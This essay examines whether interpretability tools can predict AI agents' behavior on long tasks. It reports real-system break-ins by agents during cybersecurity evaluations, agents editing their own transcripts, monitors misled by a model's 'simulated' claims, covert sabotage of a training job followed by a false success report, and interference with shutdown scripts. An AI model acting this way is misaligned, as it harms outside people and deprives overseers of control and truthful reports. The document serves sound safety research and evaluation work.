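Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) measured how much an agent's behavior depends on its earlier actions. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

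In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that all of this was a simulation.

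Anthropic later showed each tool output from the session, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly identified its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Testing how it reacted to single outputs would have greatly overestimated how readily it would recognize the real internet during a long task.

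The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure was about 15%. Software compressed the history twice during the session to make room. The figure fell almost to zero after the first compression and jumped to about 40% after the second.

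In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. When the reminder came immediately before its next turn, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With one turn in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns in between, 40%. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. A correct finding about how the model responds to a fresh reminder would therefore poorly predict its behavior three turns later.

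An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then recognized a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. How often it would stop in a longer session depends on whether its decisions are independent. Suppose the same chance applied to every later block of ten actions. If the decisions were independent, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If they were completely correlated, so that a model that continued once would always continue, the figure would stay at 5.5% however long the session lasted. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

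Single-turn tests can also give very different results from tests of whole tasks. Anthropic put a newer model, Claude Opus 5, into the Mythos 5 session at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every one-turn replay. But in a simulated exercise based on the incidents, it took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs.

The two tests differ in more than length. The replay placed Opus 5 in a session that another model had begun, while the exercise included an automated tester trying to provoke misbehavior. In the harmful runs, Opus 5 also correctly wrote that its environment was simulated. Neither figure reliably estimates how often it would attack a real system, but an assessor with only the one-turn result would have had no warning of the 31% figure.

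### Reading internals over long inputs

Researchers have known for some time that interpretability tools are weak on long agent tasks. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including agentic behavior and long chains of thought.

Long inputs are harder for probes to classify. A probe typically scores each token, and software has to combine the scores into one verdict. If it averages them, a suspicious passage of 50 tokens makes up 5% of a 1,000-token input but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one, so the average may barely change. If it uses the highest score instead, false alarms become more common as inputs get longer. Assuming independent errors, a probe that wrongly flags one token in 100,000 would flag about 1% of harmless 1,000-token inputs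 and 63% of harmless 100,000-token ones.

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect people using its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New ways of combining the probes' scores for individual tokens handled length better, but the probes also needed varied training data to work under other new conditions. The results informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. These probes detect misuse as it happens rather than forecasting what an agent will do over a long task.

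Another approach is to read an agent's activations just before it calls a tool, when software can still block the command. Researchers have trained classifiers on open models from OpenAI and Google to estimate whether the agent needs the tool and how risky the call is. A classifier like this only has to predict one step ahead, which may be enough to prevent harm but gives an assessor no information before the task starts.

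Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to summarize longer stretches of activity. Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations in an ordinary SAE, because it analyzes every token separately. The researchers instead averaged the activations over all *T* tokens in a turn and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average:

*h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T*

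Turn-averaged features were tested on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest ordinary features related to topics such as digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that turn-averaged features described a turn more completely than ordinary features 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse at identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, which often contain specific words from the text. The averaged features held up on turns 150 times longer than the average in training. However, averaging discards the order of events, so it could blur the difference between an agent that asks for permission before acting and one that acts first.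 Both comparisons also tested how well the features described a turn the model had already written, which is easier than predicting the next one.

### The July incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

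To check whether the published reports discuss the model's internals, Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and reports finding none of these words in either. This strongly suggests that neither report relies on the model's activations, though a word search can't show that nobody examined them.

Henry quotes METR as writing that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators' evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

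Internals would have been useful as a second source of evidence. A developer that keeps a model's weights can recompute its activations later by running the saved transcript through the model. But if the agent has altered the transcript, the recomputed activations will differ from the originals. To get evidence the agent can't edit, the developer has to record some of the activations, or a probe's scores, while the agent is working.

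According to OpenAI's report, the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. This claim is about monitoring what agents write, and because it concerns a past incident, it doesn't show how well the system would detect the next one.

### Explaining an action afterward

When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, it checked whether Mythos 5's internal activations showed unstated doubt about its statements that the internet was simulated. It used NLAs and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

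There were some signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements that its environment was simulated. It referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens showed raised readings for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

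Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. One NLA description mentioned a real payment page while the model was writing about a simulated one. The page was real, so the description may reflect the page's contents, regardless of what the model believed. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw the tool outputs in isolation also recognized most of them as real from text alone. So it is unclear how much the NLA added to a careful reading of the transcript.

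The researchers also looked for signs of rationalization in Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these phrases might just describe the answer, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

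Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target but then continued its task. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference makes a random error less likely, but the text of the answers also differed, because the model had to justify continuing only in the first group.

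Even a correct explanation of these sessions would not have been a prediction, because Anthropic knew which sessions had gone wrong before it examined the activations. To test whether the NLA could predict an attack, researchers would have to read its descriptions from an earlier point in many sessions and forecast which agents would go on to attack real systems. They would also need to include harmless sessions, because an NLA might describe a real environment just as often in those.

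The incidents are consistent with Anthropic's June finding that Mythos 5's internals showed awareness of its transgressions, but that finding did not indicate how harmful the model's actions would be. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioral tests. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8.

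Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Both kinds of evidence were therefore inadequate, but the company could fix the behavioral tests quickly by building that scenario and running its models in it.

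### The AISI testing incident

AISI's July evaluation differed from Anthropic's in that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

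Anthropic replayed this session to find out what affected the attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0–13%. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's rate fell from 83% to 13% when the researchers edited its notes to warn, before the attack began, that it might harm real people.

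Once the attack was underway, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to just 5%. Similar information had a large effect at the start of the task, so an assessor who tested a warning only then would have badly overestimated the chance that it would stop the attack later.

AISI ran its own investigation using simulated versions of the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in models from other developers.

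A probe could therefore have correctly detected that Mythos 5 recognized the harm but still poorly predicted whether the model would attack. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness reading had the same limitation in predicting refusals.

### Simulations that found misbehavior first

Researchers can also look for misbehavior in long tasks before it causes an incident. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented workplaces in which an agent could do serious harm. They ran models in these settings with Petri, a tool that uses another model to audit the agent and simulate its surroundings over many turns. They then read the transcripts to find clear cases of misbehavior.

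In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from a model. It had objected to the latest experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. The agent reasoned that if it canceled the job, the team would restart it. Instead, it zeroed out the data that specified what to remove, so that training would appear to succeed while removing nothing. It reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions about it.

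The team then ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did, though many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs.

These rates are imprecise. A model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 14% in this scenario. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another version might have brought out the behavior in other models. Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These are too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test made a difference.

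A scenario about a failing startup shows how much runs of the same model can differ. The founder asks GPT-5.5 to send investors a notice with a misleading figure, and the company's files show a suspicious payment to him. In one run, the model sent the notice and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then, against the founder's instructions, warned the company's lawyer and the investors.

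Correctly predicting that GPT-5.5 can recognize fraud would have been of limited use, because the model could still help conceal the fraud, refuse or act against the user. What it did depended partly on which files it had read and when. To judge why a model acted in a certain way, Lynch and colleagues considered what it seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how similar runs turned out. They treated the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect the model's actual reasons.

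The simulations showed that covert sabotage of a training job is worth looking for. Researchers could now use these transcripts to test whether activations from before the sabotage predict which runs will include it.

### Monitoring while the agent works

A monitor only needs to recognize danger soon enough to prevent it, not forecast the whole task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of advanced models should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. Live monitoring is an easier job for interpretability because the monitor can read the agent's history instead of predicting it.

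Anthropic tested how its existing monitors would have responded to three of its incidents. Probe classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of turns in every session, including many before the models reached the public internet. The probes detected hacking but didn't distinguish practice targets from real companies, so they would have blocked the assigned exercise as well as the attacks. Anthropic leaves them off in cybersecurity evaluations for that reason.

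A monitor that reads transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that its environment was simulated led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This change required no access to the model's internals, so a probe built for the same purpose should have to outperform a monitor that doesn't see the chain of thought. A probe could also repeat the original monitor's mistake if its danger score fell when the model concluded that the environment was simulated.

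A less accurate probe could still be worth running. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, as arguing that a monitor adds value if it has some signal and its errors are not closely correlated with those of the other monitors. Developers could measure a probe's added value by counting the dangerous actions it catches that the text monitors miss.

The monitor also has to work before the command runs. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but the 15 systems had already installed it.

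## How to validate interpretability for a new class of behavior

An assessor needs evidence that a probe's readings predict behavior before relying on it or skipping tests because of it. Nobody has produced that evidence for most of the behaviors discussed so far. The steps for getting it are fairly clear, but they require many cases, which is much of the difficulty.

The procedure below is a synthesis, not an established standard. It combines the way aircraft regulators accept computation with lessons from the interpretability experiments already described:

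1. Define the behavioral regime and its boundary.
2. Fix the predictions before testing.
3. Obtain outcomes from sealed direct evaluations, whose results the people making the predictions can't see.
4. Compare the predictions with those of a capable predictor that has only the transcript.
5. Report the uncertainty.
6. Test conditions just beyond the boundary.
7. Decide which tests the predictions may replace.
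8. Repeat the validation after retraining.

In a hypothetical example, a company's coding agent sometimes fails at part of a task, such as running the test suite, and then tells the user that everything worked. The company has built a probe that may predict these false reports from the agent's activations, and an assessor must decide how far to trust it.

### Defining the regime and fixing the predictions

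The regime covers one version of the model, working alone on Python projects with a command line and no browser, for up to 50 actions. Testers make one step fail in every episode, for example by removing a package the test suite needs. They count an episode as concealment if the agent's final report states or implies that the broken step succeeded. This label doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so it avoids the missing-label problem that affects probes for strategic deception.

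If some episodes had no failures, a probe could score well just by detecting failure. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart an "equivalence class". Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the coding test, the episodes where the agent admits the failure serve the same purpose as the magnet, because a probe that detects only failure will flag them too.

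A common mistake is to define the regime only by its subject, such as "concealed failures in coding", and leave out conditions that affect the result. If the probe's accuracy varies widely within the regime, for example between short and long episodes, the assessor may have made this mistake.

Before the test, the company gives the assessor a copy of the probe, the alarm threshold, and the result that would count as success. It also specifies that the probe will read the activations after the error message appears and before the agent starts its report. Karvonen and colleagues point out that investigators often take readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception could be very different from an intent to deceive. A probe that reads the activations while the agent is writing a false report might accurately detect the deception without being able to predict it.

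A company that doesn't commit to one probe can try many and report the best. If 20 useless probes each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The assessor should be suspicious if the probe in the final results differs from the deposited one, or if the company can't say how many versions it tried.

### Obtaining sealed outcomes

An independent team runs the episodes and labels the final reports. The company receives only the activations and transcripts up to the agreed moment, and returns its predictions before the team reveals any labels.

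Information can still leak if the test reuses projects that the company used to build the probe. The probe might then recognize a project where concealment is common. A large drop in accuracy on projects written after the company deposited the probe would be a sign of this.

Labeling errors are especially damaging when the behavior is rare. Suppose the agent conceals the failure in 2% of 2,000 episodes, and a grader wrongly marks 1% of the honest reports as concealment. The positive labels will include about 40 real cases and 20 false ones. A second grader should check every positive label and a random sample of the negative ones. If the second grader overturns many labels, the team needs a clearer definition of concealment or better graders.

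The agent may also recognize the staged failures as a test. The team can check for this by comparing how often the agent conceals staged failures with how often it conceals failures that occur in ordinary use. If the rates differ substantially, the sealed results may be accurate for the test but predict the agent's behavior in deployment poorly.

### What 2,000 episodes can show

At a 2% rate, 2,000 episodes give about 40 cases of concealment, though chance could easily produce anywhere from 28 to 52. If there are 40 and the probe catches 36, its measured detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 97%. The probe might therefore miss anywhere from about 3% to 24% of cases.

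The company might want to claim that the probe catches at least 95% of cases. If its true detection rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all of *n* independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no higher than 5%:

*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 59*

The probe must therefore catch 59 cases out of 59. This is the same calculation as the 3/*n* bound, applied to the probe's misses. If the company plans a larger test that allows one miss, it needs 93 cases. The number of episodes depends on how common the behavior is:

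| Rate of concealment | Episodes for 59 cases | Episodes for 93 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 295 | 465 |
| 2% | 2,950 | 4,650 |
| One in 10,000 | 590,000 | 930,000 |
| One in a million | 59 million | 93 million |

These figures are averages, so at the 2% rate, a team that wanted to be 95% sure of getting 59 cases would need about 3,600 episodes.

The honest episodes show how often the probe raises false alarms. If it flags 20 of the 1,960 honest episodes, its false-alarm rate is about 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. That may be good enough for a behavior that occurs 2% of the time. For a behavior that occurs in one session in 10,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate can hide the behavior entirely. Measuring a 1% rate that precisely would take about 3.8 million labeled harmless sessions:

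*n ≈ 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0001² ≈ 3.8 million*

These calculations assume the episodes are independent. If the 40 cases came from only eight projects, the probe might have done well because of something peculiar to one or two of them. The assessor can check whether leaving out any single project changes the detection rate much. If it does, the assessor should compute the interval by resampling whole projects instead of single episodes, which usually widens it.

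### Comparing the probe with a transcript reader

A detection rate of 90% doesn't show that the company needed to look at the activations. The assessor therefore gives a capable language model the transcript of each episode up to the same moment, and sets its threshold to produce the same number of false alarms as the probe. Suppose this reader catches 33 of the 40 cases:

| | Reader catches the case | Reader misses it |
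|---|---|---|
| Probe catches the case | 31 | 5 |
| Probe misses it | 2 | 2 |

The comparison between the probe and the reader depends on the seven cases that only one of them caught. The probe caught five of these and the reader two. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that the probe is better. Using both would catch 38 cases, but might also produce up to twice as many false alarms.

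The easiest mistake at this step is choosing a weak reader to compare with the probe. If the probe's advantage shrinks when the assessor uses a better model as the reader or gives it clearer instructions, the original comparison was probably unfair. A version of the agent trained to predict its own behavior, as in the CHIVE study, would be another good baseline.

### Testing beyond the boundary

Next, the assessor changes one condition at a time. The agent might work for 100 actions instead of 50, use a browser, switch to another programming language, or have a user who mentions a tight deadline. These tests help the assessor judge what will happen when users use the agent in slightly different ways.

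Testing an edited model on unrelated questions can reveal problems that related questions miss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edit held up on related questions, such as how to get there. But when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. Nanda said the edit may have drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. Questions about the tower's location could not distinguish these two explanations.

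Boundary tests should use conditions that differ clearly from those already tested. If the probe passes every boundary test, the assessor still doesn't know where it fails and should try harsher conditions. Aircraft regulators similarly require applicants to check their antenna software where shocks and separated flow occur.

### Deciding which tests to drop

The probe reads activations in the middle of an episode, so the agent still has to run. What it may save is the work of checking the reports. Within the regime, the company could review flagged episodes and ignore most of the others. It could also estimate how often the agent conceals failures in a new batch of episodes that nobody has labeled:

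*estimated rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

If the probe raised 278 alarms in 10,000 new episodes, the estimated rate of the behavior would be (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 2%. But the actual false-alarm rate could be from 0.6% to 1.6%, so the behavior's rate could be from about 1.3% to 2.4%. An estimate from labeling 2,000 new episodes by hand would be about as imprecise. Running the probe on more episodes would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the original validation.

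To reduce the number of runs, the company would need to make forecasts before an episode starts. For example, it could forecast the concealment rate for 20 new kinds of project and test those forecasts in the same sealed way. Success at detecting concealment halfway through an episode doesn't justify skipping those runs.

The company should also keep checking some unflagged episodes at random. If the probe stopped working completely and the agent still concealed 2% of failures, a sample of 200 unflagged episodes would contain at least one case of concealment 98% of the time. The same sample would probably not reveal a smaller decline, such as detection falling from 90% to 70%. A company has cut too much direct testing if none of its remaining tests could reveal that the probe had stopped working.

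### Repeating the validation after retraining

Retraining can change both the agent's behavior and how its activations represent that behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on which findings still hold after such changes. In some studies, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although different components carried it out. SAEs trained separately on the same kind of data may also find different features that together occupy much the same subspace. A company may therefore be right that its new model conceals failures in the same general way as the old one, but still need to refit the probe.

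Reducing the behavior makes the next validation harder. If retraining lowers the concealment rate from 2% to 0.5%, 2,000 episodes will contain only about ten cases. Even if the probe catches all ten, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the probe catches at least 74% of cases.

If the company uses the probe's score during training, the agent could also learn to conceal failures without triggering the probe. A warning sign would be that the probe raises fewer alarms while direct evaluation finds at least as much concealment as before, which is one reason to keep the sealed tests separate from training.

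### When real cases are scarce

If a behavior occurs in one in 10,000 episodes, finding 59 natural cases would require labeling about 590,000 episodes, which few companies could afford. Companies can use several substitutes for natural cases, but each requires an extra assumption.

One option is to train a model organism, in this case a copy of the agent that often conceals its failures. This assumes that planted concealment looks the same inside the model as concealment that arose naturally. To test the assumption, the company can fit the probe using only the model organism and then try it on whatever natural cases are available. Detecting 38 of 40 planted cases but only 6 of 12 natural ones would be a clear warning that the two differ. The company should also create several model organisms with different training methods and leave one out when building the probe. If the probe fails on the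 omitted one, it has probably learned the effects of particular training methods rather than concealment.

An assessor shouldn't assume that interpretability tools that succeed on model organisms will also work on natural behavior. In the CHIVE study, Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools, chosen because each had helped in auditing games on fine-tuned models, and none of them helped with natural behavior. This isn't a clean comparison, since the task also changed, from finding a hidden trait to predicting the effect of a prompt edit.

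The company could instead study a more common related behavior. For example, if the agent leaves a minor warning out of its report in 20% of episodes, about 295 episodes would give 59 cases. This assumes that leaving out a warning and hiding a failed security check involve similar internal processes. The company can rank the omissions by seriousness and measure how well the probe detects each kind. If detection falls from 95% for minor warnings to 85% for skipped tests and 70% for failed tests, the assessor should expect it to be lower still for failed security checks. A steady 95% would be more encouraging, but the internal process could still be different for security checks.

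Testers can also make the original behavior more common, for example by adding a tight deadline. They then have to assume that pressure changes how often the agent conceals a failure but not how it does so. The probe should perform equally well at several levels of pressure, including on the few cases that occur with no added pressure.

Finally, the company could rely on results from earlier models. This assumes that a probe that worked on the last model will work on the next one, perhaps after refitting. The company can test this on its own history by predicting each past model's behavior using only evidence from its predecessors. Most developers have too few comparable models for a strong test. Even if transfer worked three times out of three, and the releases counted as independent trials, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that transfer works more than 37% of the time. A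 change in training method would make past successes less relevant.

### Can the hard regimes become analyzable?

Researchers disagree about whether better tools could eventually predict deception and how models behave on adversarial inputs and long agentic tasks. Much of the debate concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts with understandable functions.

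In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability getting there within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

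Amodei's argument is strongest for deception. He writes that looking for deceit by observing a model's behavior is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but are unreliable. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which testers can currently find only by trial and error. If developers could see what makes a model vulnerable, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

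Amodei's figures suggest that interpretability is far from covering everything in a model. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A scan that covers only a few percent of them could find a problem but couldn't rule one out. Wiblin raised the same difficulty in his interview with Nanda, suggesting that deception could be in the 10% or 1% of a model that researchers don't understand. Nanda had already said that people shouldn't expect any field of safety to provide certainty that a model isn't deceptive, but that detecting deceptive models with moderate reliability would still be very useful.

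In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now starts with the simplest method that might work and measures success on proxy tasks, which give researchers objective feedback on progress toward a larger goal. One suggested task is to predict which prompt changes will stop an undesired behavior. Eight months later, Karvonen and colleagues tested almost exactly this and found that three popular tools didn't help. Their result supports using proxy tasks, because case studies alone could have left researchers believing that the tools worked.

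Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's chain of thought and change its instructions, without examining its internals. In the same interview, Nanda described models that interfered with a script meant to shut them down. A researcher on his team read their chains of thought and guessed that the models were confused about whether finishing the assigned maths problems took priority. When the team told the models that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped interfering.

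*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of fully understanding models. It compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by switching settings until it works again. Someone who does this can't predict when the software will next fail, but if they understood the cause, they could tell which changes might break it. Such understanding would be valuable to an assessor because no amount of testing under one set of conditions shows how a model behaves outside them.

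The essay cites progress in explaining simple behaviors with smaller circuits. A 2022 study explained one such behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's researchers can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in new models they trained to have simple circuits, not in models already in use. According to the essay, every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

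A critic replying to the essay doubts that full understanding is possible. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which requires knowing all the detail. The critic has also become less optimistic about explanations that fall short of proof. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable a component. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so the effect of removing a component can understate its normal role. The critic still wants ambitious research to continue because it may apply better to future systems that are very different from current ones.

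### Complexity, and whether the agent has to run

Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that studying their smallest parts is the wrong way to understand them. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. Compressing the model that much loses the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous ones.

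They cite as evidence a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The coding agent's assessor similarly worries that a probe can work well on ordinary failures but miss the unusual one that matters most.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a fair answer for the network alone, but an agent that reads web pages and runs commands is not a closed system. A narrower reply works better for the assessor, since predicting one behavior in one regime doesn't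 require explaining the whole model, and *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* readily abandons the goal of understanding AI systems down to the neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favor studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which is closer to what a probe does.

The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, and Potts himself is cautious about safety. He writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioral testing in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He cites the time GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people detected and fixed the problem without finding a responsible circuit.

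*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is to run it in the exact environment where it will act. The essay suggests that advanced AI agents will be like ecosystems, which may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict their future state without going through the intermediate steps. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. The evidence from long tasks partly fits the essay's view, since Claude Mythos 5's reaction to a reminder depended heavily on how many turns had passed since the reminder appeared.

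Commenters on the essay accept that nobody will predict every action in advance, but point out that an assessor doesn't need to. One gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. People can't predict its moves without running it, but someone who understands roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The author agrees that such coarse predictions are possible, but expects them to be limited in scope and doubts that predictions of intent will hold in unfamiliar environments. The same commenter also asks how running a model could show whether it is deceptive without giving it a real opportunity to do harm. Testers would have to fool the model into thinking a test was real, which is difficult if the model recognizes tests.

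This leaves room for coarse predictions about an agent, such as whether it tends to hide failures under pressure. The disagreement is about how reliable those predictions can become and how far they extend. Researchers can find out only by making predictions and checking them.

### Contests, standards and safety cases

Prediction contests could help validate interpretability methods on a new class of behavior. Earlier interpretability benchmarks mostly tested whether a method could recover known structure in controlled settings, including algorithms planted in small networks. In the AIMO competition proposed by Štefánik and colleagues, entrants must predict whether a model will still solve variants of a mathematics problem it has already solved, and nobody knows the mechanism in advance.

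The organizers plan to keep 30 test problems secret and use at least eight models, which gives about 240 combinations to predict. Entrants submit software that runs on the organizers' computers without internet access, and the organizers limit how often each team can submit. They plan to include confidence intervals in the final report, along with paired comparisons like the one above between the probe and the transcript reader.

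This design covers several steps of the validation procedure, but the 240 combinations share only 30 problems, so they provide less evidence than 240 independent tests would. A live leaderboard shows entrants their performance on the secret problems, so they have some opportunity to tune their methods to those problems. The planned baselines also still lack a strong transcript reader.

Researchers have also proposed standards for the claims themselves. Joshi and colleagues want each study to state exactly what quantity it estimates, what interventions would measure it, and which other explanations fit the evidence equally well. Hu and colleagues set out five principles:

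- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Check that the model uses the information researchers find in it.
- Separate the fact that a component matters from an account of what it does.
- Work out how the components depend on one another.
- Find out which parts of the explanation stay the same across conditions.

Every interpretability finding depends on how researchers measured it. A case from neuroscience illustrates this for claims about what a component does. Silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song immediately, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary loss. Someone who saw only the first experiment might wrongly conclude that the bird can't sing without that region.

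Both proposals are mainly about explanations. They would require a company to have further evidence before calling its probe a detector of dishonest intent, but they don't set a minimum detection rate. A predictor could also fail some of the five principles and still forecast well, as the attention patterns in Li and colleagues' bracket experiment did.

An assessor could apply some of this to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims from activation-reading tools by changing the prompt or the activations where possible, though they acknowledge that it is often hard to design a change that isolates the supposed cause. For the coding agent, a safety case could include the 90% detection rate, its interval and the reader's result, but not a claim that the probe provides uplift.

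Amodei argued in 2025 that governments shouldn't yet make companies scan their models' internals, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A company following such a rule could publish its deposited predictions, the sealed results and the number of probes it tried.
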